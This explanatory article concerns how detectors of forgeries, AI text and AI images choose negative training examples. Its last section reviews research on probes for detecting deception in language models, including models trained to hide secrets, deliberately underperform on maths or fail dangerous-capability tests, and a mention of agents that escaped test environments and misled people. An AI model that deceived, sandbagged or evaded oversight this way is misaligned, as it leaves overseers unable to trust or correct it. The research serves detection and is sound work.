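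Companies claim even lower rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives a false-alarm rate of 0.004 per cent on academic essays. By the 3/n rule, an outside test would need about 75,000 human-written essays with no false alarms to confirm a rate that low. Epoch AI's 495 passages can show only that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent, and that limit rises if passages by the same author resemble each other.

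The three companies may achieve these low rates by training on machine-written counterparts of human documents, like those Jabarian and Imas used in their test, but Epoch AI does not say whether any of them does. Pangram is a trained classifier whose makers credit its low false-alarm rate to "hard-negative mining", a general term for adding difficult examples to the training set. Originality.ai is a classifier trained on a large labelled collection, and GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much this varies within a text. GPTZero flagged none of the 165 scientific passages, which counts against the view that any detector based on predictability must flag formal prose.

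### Is style part of what the detector should judge?

Paragraph breaks are clearly incidental, because anyone can add them without changing who wrote the words. Predictable wording is a harder case because it results partly from how language models choose words, which makes it evidence of machine generation. But people can write predictably too, so the strength of that evidence depends on whose writing the detector is used on.

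Suppose that 90 per cent of AI texts have highly predictable wording, compared with 5 per cent of casual forum answers and 60 per cent of formal essays. Predictable wording is then 18 times as common in AI texts as in forum answers, but only 1.5 times as common as in essays. A detector trained on AI texts and forum answers would apply the factor of 18 to essays too, and so treat predictable wording in an essay as much stronger evidence of AI than it is.

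In Smirnov's comparison of scoring methods, three scores based only on a text's predictability ranked formal human writing as more machine-like than informal writing, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.91, where 0.5 would mean no preference. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which also account for how predictable such a text would normally be, had AUCs of 0.33 and 0.45, so they didn't penalise formality.

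Whether flagging a rewritten abstract is an error depends on the rule the detector is meant to enforce. If a university forbids machine-written wording, Pangram correctly flagged 64 per cent of them and missed the rest. If the university allows students to polish their own work with AI, all of those flags were false alarms. Better training examples can't settle whether a flag is an error, because two students can submit equally polished text even if only one of them came up with the ideas.

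### A thousand essays

Suppose a school uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of AI text to check 1,000 essays, 100 of which are AI-written. The chance that a flagged essay is AI-written then depends mostly on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 17% | 90 | 153 | 37% |

The higher false-positive rate, 17 per cent, is roughly what Morloher and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text, so it illustrates a detector facing unfamiliar prose and isn't an estimate for student essays. At that rate, most of the students the school accuses are innocent. If half of the essays were AI-written, 84 per cent of the flags would be correct, but the detector would flag one human-written essay in six.

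Even a low false-alarm rate gives little protection if cheats disguise their text. If all 100 cheats used a humaniser and the detector caught only four, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still flag nine of the 900 honest students, so more than two thirds of those accused would be honest.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher risk for some writers. Suppose that 100 of the 900 honest essays are in a style that the detector flags 17 per cent of the time, and that it flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 25 honest essays, an average of only 2.8 per cent, but 17 of them would be in that style, which makes up only one ninth of the honest essays. A school should therefore ask for false-alarm rates on writing like that of its own students, and should look at drafts and talk to the student before acting on a flag.

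## Choosing better negatives, or doing without them

Editors and schools can't change a detector's training examples, but its developer can. Developers have tried four main fixes: making negatives that match the genuine items, taking negatives from many more sources, leaving out one of the two classes, and obtaining the adversary's own work.

### Turning each photograph into its own negative

The museum in the worked example removed the lighting difference by photographing its proxies in its own studio. The developer of an image detector can go further and make every negative from a genuine photograph by passing it through an image generator's autoencoder, whose second half, the decoder, rebuilds the picture. The rebuilt picture shows the same scene at the same size, and the developer can save it in the same format, so subject, size and format no longer separate the classes. But the decoder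 leaves traces in the rebuilt picture, and most diffusion models use such a decoder as their last step, so the pictures they make from scratch should contain similar traces.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that rebuilding a photograph also changes how much fine detail it has. Photographs have usually lost fine detail, probably to JPEG compression, and the decoder adds some back. A detector can then learn to treat fine detail as a sign of a fake. SAFE, a detector that examines fine detail, caught 93 per cent of the rebuilt photographs, but a much smaller share when Chen and colleagues removed only the finest detail. They conclude that SAFE had relied on the amount of detail, although removing the finest detail may also have erased some of the decoder's traces.

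Their method, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), removes this difference in three steps:

1. Pass a photograph through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.
2. Use a discrete cosine transform to express the photograph and the rebuilt picture as sums of wave patterns, from very broad to very fine. For every pattern above a chosen frequency, replace the rebuilt picture's value with the photograph's.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel.

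If r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum, the finished negative is

r · photograph + (1 − r) · picture from step 2

Step 2 makes the finest detail the same in both classes, so the detector can't use it. Step 3 weakens the decoder's traces without removing them, which makes the negatives harder to tell from photographs. Harder negatives can mislead a detector, as the museum's careful copyists did, so the method needs testing on other collections.

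Chen and colleagues trained two networks of the same kind, one on photographs from COCO and their DDA negatives, and the other on photographs and plain rebuilt pictures. The table gives balanced accuracy, except for EvalGEN, which contains no photographs.

| Test collection | Plain rebuilt negatives | DDA negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 86.2% | 95.5% |
| Synthbuster | 85.2% | 94.6% |
| DRCT-2M, from 16 diffusion models | 95.8% | 97.4% |
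| SynthWildx, collected from X | 81.8% | 87.3% |
| Chameleon | 62.8% | 74.3% |
| EvalGEN, from five recent generators (fakes caught) | 84.0% | 97.1% |

The figures for SynthWildx and EvalGEN are averages of the scores for individual generators, because the paper's printed averages don't match those scores.

The improvement must come from steps 2 and 3, since nothing else differed, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. File format can't explain the GenImage result, because Chen and colleagues compressed the fakes to match the photographs. The detector also caught almost every picture from Infinity and NOVA, two generators that aren't diffusion models.

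These results are strong for a detector trained on the traces of a single decoder, but they did not carry over to the news images and debunked fakes described earlier. The DDA detector missed 62 per cent of the AI images in that collection, probably in part because matching the training classes doesn't restore traces that processing has destroyed.

A rebuilt photograph is also an odd stand-in for a fake, because it shows a real scene almost unchanged. A detector trained on such pictures learns to recognise decoder output, so it may flag a genuine photograph that somebody has sharpened with an AI tool.

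For text, developers can give both classes the same formatting, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did.

### When every negative comes from one process

If one autoencoder makes all the negatives, the detector may learn to recognise only that autoencoder's traces. Chen and colleagues' results show some sign of this. Their detector caught at least 98 per cent of photographs rebuilt by four autoencoders, but only 74 per cent of those rebuilt by the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

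Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a general version of this objection in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*. In their tests, DDA's balanced accuracy was 72.5 per cent on nine GANs and 90.0 per cent on nine diffusion models. It did no better than chance on StyleGAN-XL.

Their remedy is a second set of aligned negatives. They shrink each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then restore it to its original size with SRGAN, a GAN that enlarges pictures. The result again matches the photograph in subject, size and format but has different traces. A detector trained only on these negatives did better on GANs, and one trained only on rebuilt photographs did better on diffusion models.

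Mixing the two sets worked less well than one might expect, with noticeably weaker results on several generators. Li and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the sets. They compared the adjustments that training on each set would make to the network, using a similarity scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Similarity averaged 0.015 over 50 batches and was below zero in 14 of them, which suggests that what the detector learns from the two sets is unrelated more than contradictory. Li and colleagues instead trained a separate detector on each set, froze both, and trained a small network to combine them.

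| Pretrained network | Negatives | GANs | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | DDA | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| DINOv2-L | Two processes | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| DINOv3-L | DDA | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| DINOv3-L | Two processes | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| DINOv3-H+ | DDA | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| DINOv3-H+ | Two processes | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The second process nearly closed the gap between GANs and diffusion models for the oldest network. But replacing that network with a newer one narrowed it almost as much, without any new negatives. With the largest network, there was no gap even with DDA alone. So the objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on what the network learned before it was trained to detect fakes.

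The two-process detectors still scored 2.6 to 4.9 points higher with the newer networks. Li and colleagues also pasted pieces of the negatives into genuine photographs during training, which may account for part of that gain. It probably explains much of the improvement on pictures with only one altered region, where balanced accuracy rose from 86.6 to 93.7 per cent with the largest network. Small differences between such studies mean little, since Li and colleagues measured 82.4 per cent for DDA on Chameleon, where Chen and colleagues had measured 74.3.

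### Training on many generators

Developers can also add more kinds of negative without matching each one to a genuine item. Cozzolino and colleagues compared detectors trained on the same genuine photographs but different generated images. A detector trained on images from one GAN had an AUC of 0.93 for BigGAN and 0.59 for DiT, a diffusion model. One trained on images from a diffusion model had an AUC of 0.83 for BigGAN and 1.00 for DiT. A detector trained on both kinds of image might do well on both generators.

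*Community Forensics* (2024) takes this approach much further, with 2.7 million images from thousands of generators and as many real images. It also points out that GenImage's training and test sets contain images from the same generators. A high score on that test set is therefore no evidence that a detector trained on GenImage can recognise images from an unfamiliar generator. The benefit of training on more generators has to be measured on generators left out of training.

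How much breadth helps against an incidental feature depends on whether the added negatives lack it. Suppose the museum rephotographs a random tenth of its proxies in museum lighting. The share of proxies in museum lighting rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent, and the lighting factor falls from 19 to about 6.6. Mismatched brushwork divides the ratio by 7, which is now just enough to outweigh the lighting. The best detector for the new training data therefore accepts only museum-lit paintings with matching brushwork. It catches 43 per cent of forgeries, up from 5 per cent, but rejects 14.5 per cent of genuine works.

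If the museum instead adds proxies from twenty more auction websites, all with the same kind of lighting, the factor stays at 19 and the detector still catches 5 per cent of forgeries. GenImage has this weakness because the images from all eight of its generators are PNG files.

A broad set of negatives also can't include output from a generator that doesn't exist yet. Cozzolino and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers retrained a detector on new generators in the order of their release. The detector recognised later generators well only if their design resembled that of earlier ones. They report the same limit for detectors trained on simulated traces of several designs, which do worse on any design left out.

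Adding sources of genuine items can be just as useful and is often easier. For example, Morloher and colleagues' RoBERTa detector flagged far fewer human-written news articles after training on a more varied collection.

### Ignoring the signs of a genuine photograph

Matching and broadening both work best when the developer knows which differences to remove. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) describes a case where this was hard to know. The Corvi detector, published in 2023, had learned to treat WEBP compression as a sign of a genuine photograph. Some of its training photographs came from LSUN, whose makers had compressed them with WEBP and then saved them as PNG files, so the file names did not show the compression.

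Rajan and Lee's method doesn't require the developer to find such differences. The last layer of these detectors computes a suspicion score of the form

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Each h measures how strongly an image shows some feature, and is never below zero. A feature with a negative weight w can therefore only lower the suspicion, so it works as a sign of a genuine photograph. Rajan and Lee keep the rest of the network fixed and retrain this layer, setting any weight that becomes negative back to zero. The features an image shows can then count as evidence that it is fake, but not that it is genuine.

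The metric was average precision, which is 100 if every fake ranks as more suspicious than every photograph. In the test on FLUX, a newer generator, the Corvi detector's score rose from 57.3 to 99.3. Random ranking would score about 33 in that test.

The original detector seems to have failed because it was trained on fakes from an older generator, whose decoder can't reproduce small details such as lettering. The detector could therefore treat those details as a sign of a real photograph, but FLUX can reproduce them. To check this, Rajan and Lee rebuilt the same 3,000 photographs with both generators' autoencoders. The FLUX versions often showed more of the features that the detector counted as genuine. Compressing and resizing the FLUX images also raised the original detector's score to 74.6, presumably because this removed some of the misleading detail.

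A second detector had been trained on photographs rebuilt by the same older generator. Its score on FLUX rose from 80.6 before the change to 90.5 after it, so aligned negatives had apparently prevented only part of the problem.

The change helped even more with photographs that an AI tool had partly redrawn. On pictures with about half their pixels replaced, the Corvi detector's score rose from 6.1, close to chance in that test, to 97.5. The genuine half of such a picture no longer counts as evidence that the whole picture is real.

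The method does nothing about incidental features that are tied to the fakes. The retrained detector, like the original, gave 500 photographs higher suspicion scores after Rajan and Lee enlarged them. A detector can also learn a forbidden rule in a form the method allows. In the museum example, the method forbids "museum lighting is a sign of a genuine work" but allows "other lighting is a sign of a forgery", which is the same rule. Rajan and Lee suspect that something like this happened when they applied the restriction to a whole network from the start, because the network then did worse on genuine photographs. Retraining only the last layer reduces this risk, but they accept that it doesn't remove it.

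### Training on genuine items alone

A one-class detector uses no negatives. It learns what genuine items look like and rejects any item that is too unusual. This avoids the risk of choosing a poor stand-in for the adversary's output, but the detector still has no information about which features distinguish that output from genuine items.

In the museum example, 85.5 per cent of genuine works have museum lighting and matching brushwork, 9.5 per cent have museum lighting and other brushwork, and 5 per cent have other lighting. A one-class detector that rejects the rarest 5 per cent of genuine works will therefore apply the same lighting rule that the detector learned from poor proxies. It will reject every painting photographed outside the museum's studio, including an original that its owner photographed at home, and accept the 95 per cent of forgeries that the museum photographs in its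 studio.

Ugail, Ritch-Frel and Matuzava (2026), in *Handcrafted Feature-Assisted One-Class Learning for Artist Authentication in Historical Drawings*, built one-class detectors for ten artists. They reduced each drawing to five numbers, including its contrast, the smoothness of its texture and the complexity of its lines. For each artist, they trained a small autoencoder on 20 genuine drawings to compress the five numbers into two and then reconstruct them. It reconstructs unusual combinations badly, so the detector rejects a drawing if the reconstruction error is above a limit set so that 95 per cent of the training drawings pass.

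The detectors accepted 75 of 90 genuine drawings (83 per cent) and 77 of 810 drawings by the other artists (9.5 per cent). They rejected 17 per cent of the genuine drawings, compared with the 5 per cent or so expected from the limit, probably because the autoencoders had partly memorised the few drawings they trained on.

None of the 810 was a forgery, and the detectors did worse than average when the artists were similar. Raphael's detector accepted six of the nine Michelangelos, and Michelangelo's accepted five of the nine Raphaels. A forger imitating either artist would presumably fool that artist's detector at least as often.

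Some results may depend on how the drawings were photographed. Whistler's detector accepted five of the nine drawings by Thomas Sully, and all the images of both artists' work came from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The detector may have accepted them because the two artists draw similarly by these five measures or because the museum photographed their work in a similar way. Ugail and colleagues cropped the images and converted them to greyscale to limit such effects, but they acknowledge that paper tone and each institution's photography could still affect the numbers.

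Cozzolino and colleagues apply the same idea to AI images. They use a program that compresses photographs without loss by predicting each pixel from a smaller version of the picture and from neighbouring pixels. The program has learned only from real images. An unlikely pixel costs more to store, so the average cost shows how surprising a picture is. Since a crowd costs more to store than a blue sky even when both are genuine, they subtract the cost that the program itself expects:

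gap = actual cost − expected cost

For a typical photograph, the gap is close to zero. Cozzolino and colleagues expected generated images to take more bits to encode than predicted, and most did. But images from the generator GLIDE often took fewer, so the researchers also tried versions of the score that ignore the gap's sign.

The best of four versions had an average AUC of 0.90 over 30 test sets, slightly above the best detector trained on fakes (0.89). Its lowest AUC on any set was 0.65, while the detector trained on fakes scored 0.51 on one set. These results are impressive for a method that never trains on fakes, but its designers did look at fakes when they chose which versions to test.

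The program's performance also depended on which genuine photographs it had learned from. After training on one photo collection, Open Images, it did well in tests with photographs from LAION and badly with those from ImageNet. Cozzolino and colleagues warn that heavy compression or resizing, which is common on the web, can make the method unreliable. A photograph that has been sent between several phones may be unusual for reasons unrelated to AI.

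Doing without negatives doesn't protect a detector from deliberate attack either. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) made three detectors of this general kind accept fake images after changes people can't see.

### Collecting the adversary's own work

In the van Gogh experiments, adding a few real forgeries to the training set more than doubled the share of forgeries caught. Real forgeries aren't proxies, so in principle the detector learns the ratio the developer wants. In practice the ratio is slightly different, because a developer can collect only forgeries that somebody has exposed.

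Let c(x) be the probability that somebody exposes a forgery with measurements x, and let C be the average of this over all forgeries. Then

p(x | exposed) = p(x | adversary) · c(x) / C

and the ratio that the detector learns is

p(x | genuine) / p(x | exposed) = [p(x | genuine) / p(x | adversary)] · C / c(x)

If experts expose a certain kind of forgery one-fifth as often as the average, the detector will overestimate how likely it is to be genuine by a factor of five.

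The same selection makes the detector's test results look too good. Suppose 50 crude and 50 careful forgeries are in circulation, and experts have exposed 40 of the crude ones but only five of the careful ones. A detector that catches 95 per cent of crude forgeries and 30 per cent of careful ones would catch 88 per cent of the exposed forgeries. It would catch only 42 per cent of the 55 that still pass as originals, which are the ones a museum needs it to catch. Some of those may be in the training set, labelled as genuine.

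Retraining can make this worse if experts examine only the items the detector flags, because the new negatives will then mostly be forgeries it could already catch. A developer can prevent this by sending a random sample of accepted items for an independent check, such as a chemical analysis of the paint. A forger's confession or seized records can also reveal forgeries that nobody had suspected.

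Cost and secrecy limit how many items a developer can get. Chemical analysis is expensive, and a bank may not be allowed to share recordings of fraudulent calls that include its customers' voices. Publishing a collection would let outsiders check the detector, but it would also show forgers which of their methods the developer knows about.

The adversary's tools may also change before the developer has retrained the detector. Suppose fraudsters adopt a new voice generator every six months and the developer needs two months to collect examples and retrain. For a third of the time, the detector has not been trained on the generator in use. If it misses 10 per cent of fakes from familiar generators and 70 per cent from unfamiliar ones, it misses 30 per cent on average, three times the rate that a test on familiar fakes would show.

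Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Known Fakes*, object to relying on retraining for this reason and because it takes a lot of computing. They leave the detector unchanged and alter the image. Their system first rejects any image that already resembles the images of one known generator. It then passes the remaining images through that generator and compares the results with the generator's own images. A genuine photograph picks up the generator's traces and comes to resemble those images. A fake from another generator already has traces of its own, so the result is a mixture that resembles them less.

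This method averaged 96.7 per cent accuracy over 16 generators, compared with 86.0 per cent for the best alternative tested. But it accepts an image only if it fits as well as 95 per cent of a set of regenerated photographs so, like a one-class detector, it may reject a photograph because of unusual processing.

### Which repair suits which failure

The repairs address different failures, so a developer first has to find out why the detector misses items.

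| Repair | Incidental features | Features the adversary can imitate | A changing adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned negatives | Removes the ones that the matching covers | Little effect | Helps while new tools leave similar traces |
| Many sources | Weakens the ones that vary between sources | Helps if some sources imitate as well as the adversary does | Helps with close relatives of known tools |
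| Ignoring signs of genuineness | Removes those tied to the genuine class | Stops imitated features from excusing a fake | Fakes without any familiar trace still pass |
| Genuine items only | Can reject genuine items from new sources | No help if the imitation looks typical | Needs no new negatives, but may miss better fakes |
| The adversary's own work | Helps only if both classes are recorded alike | Gives them the right weight, apart from selection | Helps until the tools change |

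Aligned negatives are the best choice when a counterfactual edit has shown that the detector uses format or lighting, because the developer can make both classes the same in that respect. The detector can't learn how well forgers paint from aligned negatives, but it can from actual forgeries, as long as the museum photographs them in the same place as the originals.

No choice of negative examples helps if the adversary imitates everything the detector measures. The developer then needs another kind of evidence, as the museum did for forgeries with matching brushwork.

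A museum with only 30 known forgeries also has to decide whether to use them for training or testing. If it trains on them all, it has none left to measure the miss rate. Detectors trained on generated pictures did nearly as well as those trained on real forgeries for van Gogh, but much worse for Raphael, so the museum could train on generated pictures first and keep the forgeries for testing. If the detector misses many forgeries, the museum can move some into the training set, preferably all the works of certain forgers, and test on the other forgers' work.

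## Safety evaluations: instructed lies and deliberately misaligned models as stand-ins

Developers who want to detect deceit in a language model have hardly any confirmed cases to test a detector on. They most want to catch strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. For example, a model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous skills because it expects its developer to release it if it seems harmless.

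Most detectors for this purpose are probes. A probe is a small classifier that computes a suspicion score from some of a language model's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text. (The content-free probes described earlier used only a text's surface features.) Researchers hope that a model's activations differ when it lies, even if its words look honest. The genuine class consists of honest answers, and the negatives are lies.

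### Where the lies come from

Today's assistants rarely deceive unless something pushes them to, and if a model deceived skilfully, its text would give labellers little evidence of it. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. Records of such incidents could supply real negative examples, but someone would first have to establish what the agents believed and intended. None of the experiments below used such records.

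Researchers use stand-ins instead.

| Stand-in | How researchers obtain the lie | How it may differ from strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | A prompt tells the model to lie | The model is obeying, and the instruction is part of its input |
| Role-play | A prompt gives the model a character who lies or holds false beliefs | The model may treat the exchange as fiction |
| Answers written by others | The model processes a lie that a person or another model wrote | The model never chose to lie |
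| Tempting scenarios | A prompt gives the model a reason to lie but no instruction | The scenario may look like a test |
| Models trained to misbehave | Further training gives the model a secret and teaches it to deny it | The denial may be a learned reflex |

Deception is instructed if somebody told the model to deceive, and spontaneous otherwise. In experiments, even spontaneous deception usually comes from a scenario that researchers wrote to tempt the model.

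### The argument that confident labels are missing

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that none of these stand-ins can show whether a detector works on strategic deception. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether a detector catches strategic deception, researchers need some examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception and others that they can confidently label as honest.
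2. Whether an answer is strategic deception depends on what the model believes and wants, as well as on its words.
3. The available examples have simpler explanations. The model may have reacted by reflex, played a part, or come to believe its own statement.
4. To rule these out, researchers would have to establish the model's beliefs and aims, which is very hard with current models.
5. So researchers lack the examples they need, and can't yet show that any detector works on strategic deception.

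Most of the paper's evidence concerns the third premise. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to react to the name, as an opossum plays dead when threatened. To check this, an experimenter would have to change what the model believes about Alice and see whether its behaviour changes.

The evidence on role-play comes from MASK, an honesty benchmark. One of its prompts casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President the documents were safe, but it also described its character's stiff posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although writing dialogue for a lying character is not deception. When Smith and colleagues told the model it could stop role-playing, it nearly always dropped the character.

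A prompt can also change what a model believes. Gemini was very hard to talk out of claiming to be Qwen, a different company's model, when it had been told that it was Qwen, but not when it had been told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Its claim may therefore have been sincere in the first case. If so, a detector would be right not to flag it as a lie.

The fourth premise depends on three differences between language models and animals. First, a model's beliefs shift with its prompt. Second, nobody knows what a model wants, whereas a biologist can safely assume that an animal wants food. Third, in a plain conversation a model takes no actions that could contradict its words.

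Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. Such statements are easier to produce, but role-play and changes of belief make them hard to label too, and a detector of false statements would miss a model that misleads people with true ones. Researchers could take labels from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works for current models, but it labels as honest any lie that the model doesn't write about, so nobody can test a detector on such lies. They could train a known belief into a model, but would then have to check that the model holds it. They could study misbehaviour in realistic tasks, where a model's actions reveal more but also have more possible explanations. Or they could hope that detectors trained on simple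 lies also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work, but nobody can confirm it without the missing examples.

Their conclusion implies only that the detectors are untested. The first premise is the most debatable. A developer who wants to prevent harm may not need to know whether a lie was strategic, and success on several very different stand-ins is some evidence that a detector will work on another kind of lie. The strength of that evidence depends on how well detectors transfer from one stand-in to another.

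### Instructed lies and borrowed answers

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) asked four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model 1,000 factual questions, once instructing them to be honest and once to answer falsely. Probes trained on these answers had AUCs of at least 0.998 on held-out ones. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the supposed lies, the model may have given the correct answer. The probes scored these answers as high as successful lies. For the largest model, the AUC was 1.000 with only successful lies as negatives and 0.998 with only the possibly correct answers.

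The probes therefore don't respond to whether the answer is false. They may respond to an intention to deceive, which could be present even when an attempted lie turns out to be true, or only to the kind of prompt. Kumar leaves this open. Every negative example comes with the instruction to lie and no honest answer does, so by the earlier argument about ratios, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction alone.

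Kumar then tested the probes on answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. Probes trained only on plain answers did much worse, and those for the largest model fell to chance. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the average AUC on the other four was 0.979 for the second-smallest model and 0.983 for the largest. The narrow training set had evidently caused the failure, because the activations still contained enough information to separate the classes. But the lies in every style came with a deceptive instruction, so the improvement doesn't show whether the probes detect the lie or the instruction.

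Varying the style of lies is also different from varying the kind of deception. For the largest model, a probe trained on the plain instructed lies had an AUC of 0.46 on role-played deception and 0.15 on examples from MASK. The second figure is far below chance, so some feature that indicated lies in the training data probably indicated honest answers in MASK.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tested probes on ten sets of deceptive answers, using a smaller Gemma model. Training prompts designed for particular types of deception worked better than general ones. Even when the researchers picked the best prompts for each set after seeing the results, the mean AUC was only 0.797. A developer facing an unknown type of deception couldn't pick prompts this way.

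Another common shortcut is to build datasets from lies that the monitored model didn't write. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) used 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply written in advance by people or other models. Probes trained and tested on these replies had AUCs above 0.98 for every model, from 600 million to 405 billion parameters. The same kind of probe raised many more false alarms when the monitored model wrote the replies itself. For one 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies when set to catch nearly all lies. Probes trained on MASK did reasonably well with Llama models, but with Qwen models they flagged over 30 per cent of truthful replies when set to catch 90 per cent of lies.

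Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms on the models' own replies to the difference between those replies and the ones the probe was trained on. When they trained the probe on the model's own replies too, false alarms stayed low for a 70-billion-parameter model, as long as the probe was set to catch no more than 90 per cent of lies. But they had induced these lies with prompts, so the result doesn't show how the probe would perform on spontaneous deception.

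### Probes that follow the character

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered factual questions as an ordinary assistant and again as one of 15 characters who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The prompts described the character but didn't tell the model what to answer.

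In this form, a probe can tell true answers from false ones by the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt. For example, the model processed the statement that the Earth is round while it was supposed to be a flat-earther. Many of the probes failed once each false answer had a true counterpart with the same prompt.

To find out why, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests in which truth and a suspected incidental feature point in opposite directions:

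- **Likelihood.** True answers are usually the ones a model is more likely to give. Here the prompt contains a series of wrong answers and a rule that rewards them, which makes another wrong answer more likely.
- **The character's belief.** The prompt says that a character named Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to repeat it.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

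Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three and was the best at separating true answers from false ones. Its training data included correct answers that broke an instruction, so its success on the obedience test is less surprising than its success on the other two.

Smith and colleagues' argument implies that a probe may be correct when it doesn't flag a flat-earther's claims as lies, because the model is playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues count such claims as lies because they contradict what the model asserts as an assistant, and because users see the same false content either way. Counting them as lies makes sense for protecting users, but it makes the role-play results weaker evidence about strategic deception. This choice doesn't affect the obedience test, because that test involves no character.

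### From instructed to spontaneous deception

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, directly measured how much worse a probe performs when it is trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B a scenario and a fact. Some prompts then told it to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. A second model judged which of the uninstructed answers were deceptive.

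| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 100% | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 98.0% | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 93.4% | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 89.3% | 0.918 |

The probe trained on instructed lies scored only about four percentage points lower than one trained on spontaneous lies, the best result here for this stand-in. That somewhat overstates how well the stand-in works, because the figure comes from the version of the probe that transferred best, and a developer without spontaneous lies couldn't have known to choose it. That version was trained on the last token of the prompt and then scored the answer. When Luikham also had probes distinguish fabrication from omission, one trained on the instructed answers correctly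 identified only 16 per cent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions.

Luikham suggests that probes trained on spontaneous lies transfer better because those lies leave subtler traces, or because their noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on one setting. Another likely reason is that the prompt didn't reveal the label, so the probe had to use the answer instead of recognising an instruction. Honest and deceptive answers both came from prompts with an incentive, and a probe applied at the end of those prompts, before the answer, had an AUC of only 0.60.

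These results cover one model, and another model wrote all the scenarios, so the "spontaneous" lies are stand-ins too.

### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers can also train a model to have a secret and deny it. They call this a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) built 13 of them at the UK's AI Security Institute from two versions of the Qwen model. One assumes that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a third invents citations when asked about AI safety.

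Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on them:

- The **Apollo probe** learns from true and false statements combined with instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The **Did-You-Lie probe** asks the model whether it has just lied and examines the activations at its yes or no.
- The **unrelated-questions detector** asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and uses how likely the model is to answer each with yes.
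- A **judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's answer and its written reasoning.

The table compares the first three on instructed lies and on the trained models, using medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, instructed | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

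The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but its AUC is well above chance. Much of its failure came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set so that the probe flagged 1 per cent of answers to ordinary requests. A developer could choose a better threshold with examples of the model's hidden lies, but wouldn't have any such examples.

The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the secret about the user's gender into a prompt instead of training it in, the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector did about as badly as they had on the trained version, so the training wasn't the main cause of their failure. The Did-You-Lie probe was 85 per cent accurate on the prompted version, which suggests that the training weakened it.

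The judge had a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent on the trained models. This comparison favours the judge, because it read the models' written reasoning and the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning revealed the secret.

A detector's failure on such a model is hard to interpret if the model doesn't hold the belief it is supposed to hide. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of these models and found little evidence that most of them held such beliefs. They tested their own models with tasks that require the secret but don't mention it, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. The newer Qwen models acted on the trained belief in 78 per cent of these cases and the older ones in 60 per cent. The best of the earlier models mentioned for comparison, which was trained to believe that its user is male,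 did so in 49 per cent.

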